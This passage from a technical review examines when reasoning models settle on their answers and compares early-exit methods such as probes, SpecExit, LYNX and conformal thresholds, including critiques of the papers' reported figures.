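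After the first $i$ of a trace's $n$ sentences, they close the reasoning and start the answer for the model, which then reads

$$X_i = P + \text{start marker} + C_i + \text{end marker} + S.$$

Here $P$ is the question, $C_i$ is the first $i$ sentences, and $S$ is a phrase that introduces the final answer. $X_0$ contains no reasoning and $X_n$ contains all of it. The step confidence is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer:

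$$p_i = \max_v P(v \mid X_i).$$

Scalena and colleagues then set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence with the full trace, $\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$. At or below the threshold, they label the sentence "no guess". Above it, they label the sentence a temporary guess if the forced answer differs from the one at the end of the trace, and a final guess if the two match. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence:

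$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5, the confidence might be 0.30 before any reasoning, 0.35 after step 1, 0.90 after step 2, 0.95 after step 3, and 0.98 at the end. The forced answer is 70 after step 2 and 60 after step 3. The threshold is 0.64, so step 1 is no guess, step 2 is a temporary guess, and steps 3 to 5 are final guesses. But the confidence rises most at step 2, so the formula would put the boundary there, where the forced answer is still wrong.

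An appendix to the paper describes $p_i$ differently, as the probability of the first token of the model's final answer. This would put the boundary at step 3, but then a temporary guess could hardly ever pass the threshold. The ambiguity probably matters little, because nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's forced answers after the boundary on MATH-500 match its final answer.

In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, and confidence was mostly close to either its starting or final level. This suggests that answers settle abruptly. The size of the rise matters because every trace has a largest rise, even if confidence grows gradually.

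Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a temporary guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The temporary guesses were not random, since two of the model's traces on the same problem typically shared 71% of the distinct temporary guesses found in either.

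The wording of a trace barely indicates where the boundary is. Words such as "wait" and "but" began sentences about as often after the boundary as before it.

### Damaging the text after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces. They added or subtracted up to 5, then forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the original answer stayed the same.

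| Share of numbers corrupted | Damage before the boundary | Damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The model still uses the text it writes after its answer has settled. When half of the numbers in that later text were corrupted, 28% of the answers changed, even though the text that had produced the answer was intact. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the researchers make when they call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer but has little or no influence on it.

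The comparison is also uneven, because the model still has an intact solution to use when only the text after the boundary is corrupted, but has nothing except corrupted text when the corruption starts before it. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier text and keep the later text intact. Many answers might stay the same, because the later text often repeats the answer and models can copy it, as some did with Garcia's planted wrong answers.

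Incorrect reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need reasoning to reach that answer. Cox and colleagues found that removing the reasoning seldom changed a chat model's answer, but replacing it with incorrect reasoning did so more often. On the anachronism task, the replacement changed more than half of the answers in all five models.

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer is an intervention, since the model might otherwise have kept questioning that answer. They also note that always taking the most probable answer hides smaller changes. If a re-check lowered an answer's probability from 95% to 60%, the forced answer would stay the same, but sampled answers would differ from it much more often. They show only that confidence stays above the halfway threshold after the boundary, which still allows a large drop.

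They also list functions that their method can't detect. The later text might help the model calibrate its confidence or respond to follow-up questions, and it might have had a role during training that is no longer visible.

Ordinary chains of thought have less text after the point where the answer depends most on the reasoning. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models not trained to write long traces. They corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative fell. The drop was largest 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, which was step 5 of 6 on grade-school problems.

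### Different questions, different measures

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces on questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. They also excluded traces where reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, and traces where two different answers began with the same token. For Gemma 4 on AIME, this last rule alone removed 51 of 90 traces.

Excluding questions that need no reasoning makes sense in a study of how reasoning produces an answer, but it removes the cases where performative reasoning is strongest, such as the MMLU questions whose answers Boppana and colleagues could read from the start. The two studies therefore cover different questions, and neither confirms the other. Because the exclusion removes each model's easiest questions, it may also help explain why Scalena and colleagues found that model choice mattered more than difficulty. In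 ordinary use, the share of text after the boundary is probably larger, because the answers to the excluded questions would often have settled before the first sentence.

*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures when the correct answer first appears in a trace, which is not the same as when the answer settles. It uses a language model to find the first step that contains the correct answer, then divides that step's number by the total number of steps. The median ratio was 0.327 for QwQ-32B and 0.427 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in between. The ratio varied widely between traces, so no single stopping point would suit all of them.

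This ratio depends on how the trace is divided into steps. In the invented trace, the correct answer first appears in step 3 of 5, for a ratio of 0.6, but step 3 ends after only 25% of the tokens. A judge given the correct answer may also find it in an unfinished calculation, before the model has settled on it.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the first candidate answer, right or wrong, in traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* uses trial answers, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses forced answers. The table shows how much of the trace comes after each point.

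| Source | Starting point | Share of the trace after it |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | First candidate answer in the text | 17–48% of tokens |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) | Trial answer first matches the final one | 41–52% of tokens |
| Tu and colleagues | Correct answer first appears in the text | 57–67% of steps (medians) |
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in confidence | 32–57% of tokens (gpt-oss-20b); 77–87% (Gemma 4) |
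| Zhai and colleagues | Forced answer is first correct | 61–93% of steps |

The highest figures, from Zhai and colleagues, need the most caution. They considered only traces that ended in a correct answer. In six of their eight combinations of model and dataset, the model typically answered correctly when forced to answer after the first step, which may only restate the problem. They did not test the models without reasoning, so many of these questions may have needed none.

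A second test supports this reading. When GPT-4o mini read the same partial traces and gave the answer, the removable share for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 31%. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell only from 69% to 58%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style of trace. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can solve many of the problems directly and GPT-4o mini can't.

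### Detecting the boundary from hidden states

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to predict the stage instead. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of each sentence, pools a window of recent text, and labels the stage "no guess", "temporary guess" or "final guess". They trained it on half of the MATH-500 questions and counted the boundary as found once the probe predicted "final guess" for two sentences in a row.

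| Model | Test questions | Too early | Never | Exactly at the boundary | Median delay (share of trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| | Other three datasets | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| Gemma 4 | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| | Other three datasets | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| | Other three datasets | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

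The probe usually detects that the answer has settled, but often late. The paper's detection rates, which mostly exceed 90%, make the probe look better than that. The paper defines the detection rate as the share of traces in which the probe fires within two sentences after the boundary. This definition can't be correct for Gemma 4, which has a rate of 98 to 99% on datasets where the median delay is at least a quarter of the trace. The rates probably count any detection after the boundary. An appendix also reports much better results for Gemma 4's best probe, with 5% of detections too early and none missed.

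Scalena and colleagues' probe may rely partly on concluding phrases. Tu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on hidden states to predict whether the correct answer had already appeared. It was right 92 to 95% of the time, but it often fired just after phrases such as "Final answer" or "In conclusion". When such a conclusion was wrong, the network could fire before the model corrected it. Scalena and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that reads only the text, so their results don't show how much it depends on similar cues.

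### Testing whether the model is ready to stop

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, look for MLP units that keep a model reasoning after it has stated a correct answer. They briefly set individual units in the last eight layers to zero after the answer and measure how much more likely the model becomes to stop. They exclude units whose removal makes the answer less likely. In Qwen3-8B, they select 256 units.

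They measure the inclination to stop by the stop margin, which is the score of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest score of any other token:

$$h = \ell_{\text{stop}} - \max_{v \neq \text{stop}} \ell_v.$$

Let $h_B$ be the ordinary margin, $h_T$ the margin with the selected units set to zero, and $h_{R_1}$ and $h_{R_2}$ the margins after zeroing two random sets of the same size. Two numbers summarize the response:

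$$c = h_T - \max(h_{R_1}, h_{R_2}), \qquad d = \max_i |h_{R_i} - h_B|.$$

Suppose the ordinary margin is −8. Zeroing the selected units raises it to 1, while zeroing the random sets gives −7.8 and −8.3. Then $c$ is 8.8 and $d$ is 0.3, so zeroing the selected units has a large effect and zeroing the random sets has almost none.

On mathematics problems, the method ends the trace and returns the stated answer if $c$ is at least 6 and $d$ is at most 0.75. It also stops if the ordinary margin favors stopping. It doesn't stop if the question asks for several values and the answer gives only one. If the trace continues, it resumes from the undisturbed state, so the test never changes what the model writes.

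The main experiment used 512 traces on 256 MATH problems, from a version of Qwen3-8B with about 30% of its weights set to zero. The intervention test ended 86 traces early, all with correct answers. After accounting for the tests' overhead, the method saved 2.60% of the reasoning tokens. All 428 traces that would have ended correctly still did, and six that would have ended wrong became correct. In those six, the model had already stated the right answer and would have lost it by continuing, either by changing it or perhaps by reaching the 8,192-token limit.

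Qi and Jiang then tried a stricter version on 2,048 non-mathematical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using Qwen3-1.7B. The stricter version saved 1.145% of the tokens, corrected five answers and made no correct answer wrong. But 71 of its 190 early exits returned a wrong answer, and $c$ predicted correctness at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.502. Most of the 71 would also have been wrong if the model had continued, so an answer can settle without being correct. The model's preference for its stated answer over the other options, measured by forcing a choice, predicted correctness somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.665.

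Qi and Jiang conclude that the response measures how stable the model's decision is. An earlier test casts doubt on even this. On 128 MATH traces from Qwen3-1.7B, an earlier version of the rule ended 39 traces, four of them with wrong answers. In three of those four, the model would have corrected itself if it had continued, so its answer had not settled, yet $c$ was between 8.4 and 9.4. The response seems to measure how ready the model is to stop once the selected units are silent, which usually but not always coincides with a settled answer. Qi and Jiang then lowered the limit on $d$ for this model, and all 54 exits in the next test were correct.

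Permanent changes based on the same kind of analysis did not reliably shorten reasoning. One added 170 tokens per problem. Another saved 173 on 128 problems, but only 18 on a new set of 512, too few to distinguish from zero. The units may support useful computation at other points in the trace, which would explain why a brief test is safer than removing them.

### Why models continue

One explanation is that training usually doesn't penalize length. Zhai and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. Intuitively, more reasoning might fix a mistake, and the reward doesn't penalize it. If $A(T)$ is the chance of a correct answer after $T$ steps, the expected reward for stopping at $T$ is $A(T)$, or $A(T) - \lambda T$ with a penalty of $\lambda$ per step. If accuracy always rises a little with more steps, only the penalized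 reward has a best stopping point.

That conclusion holds only if accuracy keeps rising. If accuracy levels off, stopping there is as good as continuing. If it falls, as it did on average in Guan and colleagues' traces, stopping earlier is better. The argument explains why training doesn't discourage long traces, but not why models learn to write text that adds nothing to accuracy.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, propose a mechanism for this. They studied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several responses to each problem and training favors those that score above the group's average. Every part of a successful response gets the same credit. In simplified form, the update from a response with advantage $A$, its reward relative to the group, is proportional to

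$$A\left(\sum_{s \le k^*} \psi_s + \sum_{s > k^*} \psi_s\right),$$

where $\psi_s$ is the change that makes sentence $s$ more likely, and $k^*$ is the first sentence by which the correct answer has appeared. Because the same $A$ multiplies both sums, training reinforces checking after the answer along with the reasoning that found it. The checking doesn't have to improve the answer. It only has to be more common in successful responses.

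Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format alone. On the same problem, successful responses repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones. Words associated with checking became more frequent during training, both before and after the correct answer appeared. This evidence comes from one training run, and longer responses would contain more such words anyway.

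They also changed the training signal directly, by training the model to prefer copies of successful responses that were cut off soon after the answer over the originals. This shortened the reasoning, mostly after the answer, while preserving performance on mathematics, science and programming. The result shows that the training signal can control how much checking follows the answer. It is weaker evidence that shared credit originally caused the checking, because a preference for shorter responses would probably reduce checking whatever its cause.

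Models can also learn to check their answers by imitation, without any reward. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on correct traces, cutting them at different points from the first to the sixth candidate answer and keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on traces with more checking made the models' responses longer. Accuracy rose by 4.05 percentage points between the first cut and the sixth, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Text that contributes little to the answer in its own trace can therefore be useful as training data, which gives developers a reason to keep it.

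If checking is a habit, it should continue even when it is hardly needed. Kang and colleagues found that models re-examined their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites cases in which models resumed reasoning after being told to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given. Tu and colleagues began Qwen3-4B-Thinking's trace with a statement that the thinking was finished, and the model still wrote an average of 4,362 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 6,768 normally.

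Only a little of the checking is useful. In Kang and colleagues' data, more than 90% of re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Continuing past the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, where checking after the answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing their format.

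A model can't predict which check will find an error. Qi and Jiang tried to separate useful checking from repetition. They sorted 96 traces into repetition, verification, revision and the search for alternatives, then compared how the stop margin responded in each group. The differences between groups did not replicate in a second set of traces, so suppressing the selected units doesn't show whether the next stretch of text would be useful.

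The last explanation is that the model has information that its answer has settled but doesn't use it to stop. Probes provide evidence that the model has this information. Ye and colleagues give an extreme example of a model failing to use information that a probe can read. On a bracket-matching task, a probe on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states identified how deeply the brackets were nested with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. Nesting depth is not a signal to stop, however, so the example supports this explanation only indirectly.

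The evidence for the second half is mixed. Qi and Jiang's intervention is consistent with it, because silencing a few hundred units often makes the model much more likely to stop. But they chose those units for that effect, so the result doesn't show that the units override a signal that the answer has settled. Models also seem to make some use of their confidence, since Boppana and colleagues found fewer turning points in traces where the probe was consistently confident.

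These explanations can all be true at once. Training may reinforce checking because it is not penalized and accompanies success, and the resulting habit may outweigh the model's information that the answer has settled. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a preference for stopping soon after the answer and one without, and apply the same probes to both. If the probes detected a settled answer equally well in both copies but only one stopped there, the training would have changed only how the model used that information.

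## How do hidden-state signals decide when to stop?

If a model does not stop when its answer has settled, the software that runs it can end the trace instead. Published methods differ in what they predict and where they check, but nearly all of them follow the same steps:

1. Let the model write until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the end of a sentence or the word "wait".
2. Take the hidden state at that token, from one layer or several.
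3. Use a probe to turn the hidden state into a score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold. If the score is too low, let the model continue to the next checkpoint.
5. If the score is high enough, insert the marker that closes the reasoning.
6. Have the model answer from the reasoning so far.

With checkpoints $C$, scores $s_t$ and threshold $\tau$, the trace ends at

$$t_{\text{exit}} = \min\{t \in C : s_t \ge \tau\}.$$

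If no score passes, the model finishes the trace as usual.

Suppose a trace would run to 8,000 tokens without early stopping. It reaches a wrong answer at token 2,000, which the probe scores at 0.62, and the right answer at token 3,500, which the probe scores at 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9, the trace ends at token 3,500 with the right answer and saves 4,500 tokens, or 56%. With a threshold of 0.6, it ends at token 2,000 with the wrong answer and saves 75%. With a threshold of 0.95, it runs to the end and saves no tokens.

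The rule stops the trace at the first score that passes, so one score that is too high can end a trace wrongly, and better scores later can't undo it. Adding checkpoints creates more opportunities to save tokens but also more opportunities for this mistake.

### What the score means and where the rule checks it

Zhang and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues, and Scalena and colleagues each added an exit rule to a probe they had built to study reasoning. Three other groups designed their probes for stopping: Yang, Bai and colleagues in *SpecExit* (September 2025), Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues in *LYNX* (December 2025), and Fu, Peng and colleagues in *BLADE* (July 2026).

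| Source | What a high score predicts | Checkpoints | When the trace ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The answer just stated is correct | After each intermediate answer | Score above a fixed threshold |
| Boppana and colleagues | The model will finally choose this option | Every step | Top option's probability above a fixed threshold |
| Scalena and colleagues | A forced answer would match the final one | Every sentence | Several "final guess" predictions in a row |
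| Yang and colleagues | The model is confident and near the point where its answer is available | Every paragraph | Three smoothed signals all pass preset thresholds |
| Akgül and colleagues | A forced answer would be correct | "Hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" | Score passes a conformal threshold |
| Fu and colleagues | Forced answers would be reliably correct | Every sentence and every expression of self-doubt | Score passes a conformal threshold, twice in a row at sentence ends |

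Even a perfect probe is limited by what it is trained to predict. A perfect final-answer probe would give the same answers as the full trace, including the wrong ones, with fewer tokens. A perfect correctness probe could be more accurate, because it would stop at a right answer that the model would later abandon. But it would never stop early on a question that the model can't solve, and those traces are often the longest. A final-answer probe could end them as soon as the model had settled on its wrong answer.

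LYNX and BLADE estimate whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, meaning that the model would answer correctly if forced to answer from it. Reasoning can be sufficient before an answer appears in the text, and on an easy question it may be sufficient from the first sentence.

### Exits replayed on finished traces

Zhang, Boppana, Scalena and their colleagues all tested their stopping rules on finished traces. A probe that only reads hidden states doesn't change the text before the exit, so replaying a finished trace measures accuracy fairly as long as the rule uses nothing from later in the trace. Replaying doesn't measure how long the method takes.

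Zhang and colleagues replayed traces of up to 10,000 tokens that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for the MATH test problems. The full traces gave the right answer 88.6% of the time. With a threshold of 0.85, the stopping rule used about 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%, or about two fewer correct answers in 500 problems. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Both thresholds come from a sweep over the test problems, so a threshold fixed beforehand might do slightly worse.

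The researchers also compared the probe with a rule that always stops after the same number of intermediate answers. At similar token use, stopping with the probe (at a threshold of 0.8) gave 87.4% accuracy, and the fixed rule gave about 82.5%, so the probe adapts usefully to individual traces. But in the replay, the probe had information that a live system wouldn't have, because the chunks it scored came from the complete trace, and merging chunks sometimes requires looking at later text.

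Boppana and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at the first step where the probe's probability for one option reached a set threshold, and took that option as the answer. This method doesn't require a forced answer, but it works only for questions with a fixed list of options. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. For example, if a model was originally right 90% of the time, keeping 97% of its performance would make it right about 87% of the time.

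The paper's abstract gives different token savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't give the threshold. The two pairs of figures probably come from different points on the same curves, since a lower threshold saves more tokens.

A fixed threshold works across datasets only if a given probe confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on each. R1's probe, trained on MMLU, stayed well calibrated on GPQA-Diamond, but the probe for GPT-OSS was overconfident there, so the same threshold would accept more wrong answers.

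Scalena and colleagues cut each trace once the probe had predicted "final guess" for $k$ sentences in a row, then had the model answer from the shortened trace. On MATH-500, where full traces were right 80% of the time, $k=1$ saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy (about 71%), while $k=5$ saved 26% and kept 98% (about 78%). Requiring five predictions in a row instead of one recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that many of the bad exits came from isolated probe errors.

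With $k=2$, the same probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The abstract gives a saving of "up to 55%", which matches the highest median in a table of where the probes fired, but the conclusion gives a maximum of 35%.

### SpecExit: signals from the draft model

Checking whether to stop takes time, especially if the model has to write trial answers, and this can cancel out the time saved by a shorter trace. Yang and colleagues' SpecExit avoids separate checks by building the exit signals into speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model verifies them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. The draft model already works from the large model's hidden states,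 so SpecExit only has to add three outputs to the draft model's last linear layer to predict confidence, progress and remaining length. The rest of the layer scores possible next tokens as usual.

To make the training labels, the researchers take a finished trace and insert the end-of-thinking marker after successive paragraphs. They find the earliest point where the model gives the same answer as it did after the full trace, and discard everything after it. They label progress from 0 to 1 over the part they keep, and measure remaining length to the end of that part. The confidence label is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

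These labels partly fix a weakness of ordinary progress probes, which count re-checking as progress. When the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5 first reaches 60, SpecExit's progress label would already be 1 instead of 0.25, because the two re-checks have been removed. However, the draft model is never trained on text from after that point, so if it fails to stop there, its later predictions may be less reliable.

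During generation, SpecExit smooths each signal $s_t$ by combining it with the previous smoothed value:

$$x_t = 0.1\,s_t + 0.9\,x_{t-1}.$$

At each paragraph break, the method ends the reasoning if smoothed confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and fewer than 200 tokens remain. Smoothing prevents a brief spike in confidence from ending the trace. If raw confidence jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the smoothed value would need 16 updates to pass 0.8. Removing the smoothing shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces but lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 86.3% to 80.4%.

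Each signal also had a different problem when Yang and colleagues used it alone. Confidence saved the most tokens but lowered accuracy on hard benchmarks. Remaining length often stopped reasoning too early on hard problems, because the predicted length was low while the model was still summarizing the question. Progress fluctuated too much during self-checking to be reliable.

Yang and colleagues measured total running time as well as the number of tokens. They compared SpecExit with EAGLE3, a speculative decoder that they trained on the same data without the exit signals. The table lists EAGLE3's accuracy first, then SpecExit's. A speedup below 1 means that SpecExit was slower.

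| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: accuracy | Tokens saved | Speedup | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8 / 93.8% | 54% | 1.85 | 79.3 / 75.3% | 66% | 2.46 |
| MATH-500 | 96.6 / 96.8% | 28% | 1.08 | 80.8 / 80.6% | 68% | 1.70 |
| AIME | 80.0 / 90.0% | 10% | 0.91 | 30.0 / 36.7% | 68% | 1.30 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 87.2 / 89.6% | 17% | 1.40 | 78.7 / 81.7% | 42% | 2.93 |
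| GPQA-Diamond | 67.7 / 68.7% | 22% | 1.55 | 43.9 / 46.0% | 22% | 1.37 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95.7 / 94.5% | 68% | 2.30 | 59.2 / 50.3% | 64% | 1.96 |

SpecExit's abstract reports a 66% reduction in average length and a 2.5-fold speedup. Both figures match a single case, the Llama model on GSM8K. The average reduction in length across all twelve cases is 44%. On AIME, Qwen generated 10% fewer tokens with SpecExit but took 10% longer. Token counts are therefore a poor substitute for measured time, perhaps because a few long responses can determine when a whole batch finishes.

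The largest apparent loss of accuracy, from 59.2% to 50.3% on ARC-Challenge, may not be due to early exit. The large model scored 59.2% with speculative decoding but 49.9% without it. Speculative decoding should not change how often the model is right, so the 59.2% is the score that needs explaining.

### LYNX: stopping at "wait"

Akgül and colleagues check whether to stop only where the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", which they call cues. To label a cue, they cut the trace just before it, make the model answer and compare its answer with the correct one. This requires an answer key but no second model to find and judge intermediate answers. The probe, a small neural network, reads the hidden state at the cue from two middle layers and the last layer.

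In one example, the model must find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. The model restates the question and writes "Hmm". The probe's score at that point is 0.84, and the model continues reasoning. It then works out the answer, 3, and writes "Wait". The score is now close to 1, so LYNX stops the reasoning and answers after 258 tokens. Without early stopping, the model checks the sum repeatedly and uses 1,105 tokens.

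The researchers trained one probe for each of three reasoning models, using only problems from MATH. For the smallest model, they used 2,800 problems for training and 1,400 for setting the threshold. For the other two, they used half as many of each. A user picks a confidence level, and calibration converts it to a threshold.

### How a conformal threshold works

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate. It uses only the ranking of the scores on a separate set of calibration examples, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. This is useful for LYNX because the weighted loss used to train its probe can distort the probe's probabilities.

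Suppose the calibration set contains 19 cues where a forced answer was wrong, and the user accepts an error rate of 10%, written $\delta = 0.1$. Sort the probe's scores for these $n = 19$ cues from lowest to highest and take the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18.$$

If the three highest of the 19 scores are 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95, the score at rank 18, counting from the lowest, is 0.88, so the model stops only at scores above 0.88. If a new cue where a forced answer would be wrong comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the chance of a wrong exit at that cue is 2 in 20, or 10%.

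In the 8,000-token example, this threshold rejects the wrong answer scored 0.62 and accepts the right one scored 0.93. At an error rate of 5%, the rank is 19 and the threshold is 0.95, so the trace would run to the end. At 1%, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the calibration set is too small to justify any exit.

The formulas printed in the LYNX paper instead calibrate on the cues where the forced answer was right, and stop at any score that is not unusually low for such a cue. If the second-lowest score among 19 such cues was 0.35, then at 90% confidence the rule would stop at any score of 0.35 or more, including the wrong answer scored 0.62. This limits how often the rule misses a safe exit, but it doesn't limit how often the rule stops on a wrong answer. The rule would also stop more readily as the chosen confidence rises, whereas the published results show the opposite.

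The paper's examples use a different rule from the printed formula. At each cue, the rule checks which of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" calibration can't rule out, and it stops the trace only when "safe" alone remains. At the first "Hmm" in the robe problem, both labels remain, so the trace continues, but the printed formula would have stopped it there. The results probably come from the rule in the examples, which resembles the calculation above.

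### Results at different confidence levels

The table shows LYNX's accuracy, followed by the share of tokens saved. The models always chose the most probable token, and their reasoning was capped at 13,000 tokens.

| Confidence level | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | QwQ-32B, GSM8K | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 68.0% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 70.0% | 84.6% |
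| 0.97 | 74.6% / 26% | 94.8% / 14% | 91.4% / 14% | 66.7% / 12% | 84.5% / 11% |
| 0.95 | 76.2% / 35% | 93.7% / 26% | 90.8% / 22% | 63.3% / 19% | 84.9% / 25% |
| 0.90 | 75.8% / 47% | 92.7% / 33% | 89.0% / 29% | 63.3% / 24% | 84.8% / 35% |
| 0.80 | 70.2% / 60% | 90.4% / 45% | 87.0% / 36% | 50.0% / 33% | 84.9% / 46% |
| 0.70 | 60.2% / 73% | 84.1% / 58% | 79.8% / 50% | 46.7% / 41% | 84.4% / 61% |

For QwQ-32B, the stronger model, savings of more than about a quarter usually reduced accuracy in mathematics. The 1.5B model became more accurate with early exit, rising from 68.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500, a gain of 8.2 points. The abstract overstates this gain as up to 12 points, which is the relative change in percent.

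The abstract also says LYNX recovers the original accuracy on AIME 2024 with more than half of the tokens removed. This is true of the 1.5B model, which solved 7 of the 30 problems with or without LYNX. At the same confidence level (0.70), QwQ-32B solved 14 problems with LYNX, down from 21 without it.

Some of the gains come from traces that would otherwise have reached the token limit. The clearest case is the third model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. On GSM8K, its traces averaged 12,965 tokens, almost the full limit, and 65.0% of its answers were right. With LYNX at a confidence level of 0.98, it used 1,046 tokens and was right 85.5% of the time. Akgül and colleagues explain that many of the original traces hit the limit without giving an answer. Any rule that forced an answer before the limit would have produced part of this gain.

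On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, QwQ-32B kept its accuracy with 61% fewer tokens. Akgül and colleagues take such results as evidence that the probe, trained only on mathematics, detects in general when a model has reasoned enough. The result shows that stopping early is safe on these questions, but it doesn't show that the probe picks the right moment. If the model can answer most of them with little reasoning, it could stop at almost any point without losing accuracy.

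### What the guarantee covers

Akgül and colleagues state that an exit is right with probability at least $1-\delta$. The calculation with 19 cues supports a weaker guarantee, that the rule stops with probability at most $\delta$ at an unsafe cue, meaning one where stopping would be wrong. The share of exits that are wrong also depends on how common unsafe cues are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cues are unsafe and $\delta$ is 10%. Up to 90 unsafe cues then pass the threshold. If all 90 pass, along with 80 of the 100 safe cues, 90 of the 170 exits, or 53%, are wrong. Standard conformal prediction calibrates on safe and unsafe cues together, which guarantees only that the remaining labels include the true one at 90% of all cues.

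The guarantee also applies only to a single cue, but a trace contains many, and the rule stops at the first one that passes. If a trace has ten unsafe cues, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. It is 40% if the cues are independent, and lower if the probe tends to give the same result throughout a trace.

Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, prove the same point for networks that can stop at different layers rather than at different places in a trace. They construct a network with $L$ exits, each confidently wrong on a separate fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs. Every exit meets its target error rate of $\alpha$, but a rule that takes the first confident exit is wrong on all of those fractions, so its error rate is $L\alpha$. In text classification tests, the label sets returned by separately calibrated exits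 contained the true label 81.4% of the time, below the 90% target.

Dividing the allowed error among the exits restores the guarantee but can make the rule useless. In Habib and Shihab's image experiments, with 100 calibration examples and 12 or more exits, the rule returned all 100 possible labels every time. They instead calibrate a single number for the whole path through the network, the highest score along it. This method reached 90.1% on the text tasks.

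The same idea would work for reasoning traces. The threshold would be set from the highest score in each calibration trace at any cue where stopping would be wrong. A new trace can exit wrongly only if its own maximum passes the threshold, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ however many cues the trace contains. Using one number per trace also avoids treating cues from the same trace as independent examples. The threshold would be higher, so the savings would shrink.

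The ranking argument does not apply if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, because it requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Akgül and colleagues calibrated on MATH and acknowledge that the error rate may drift on other data. Harder questions may produce more wrong answers with high scores. For example, Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe overestimated correctness on AIME.

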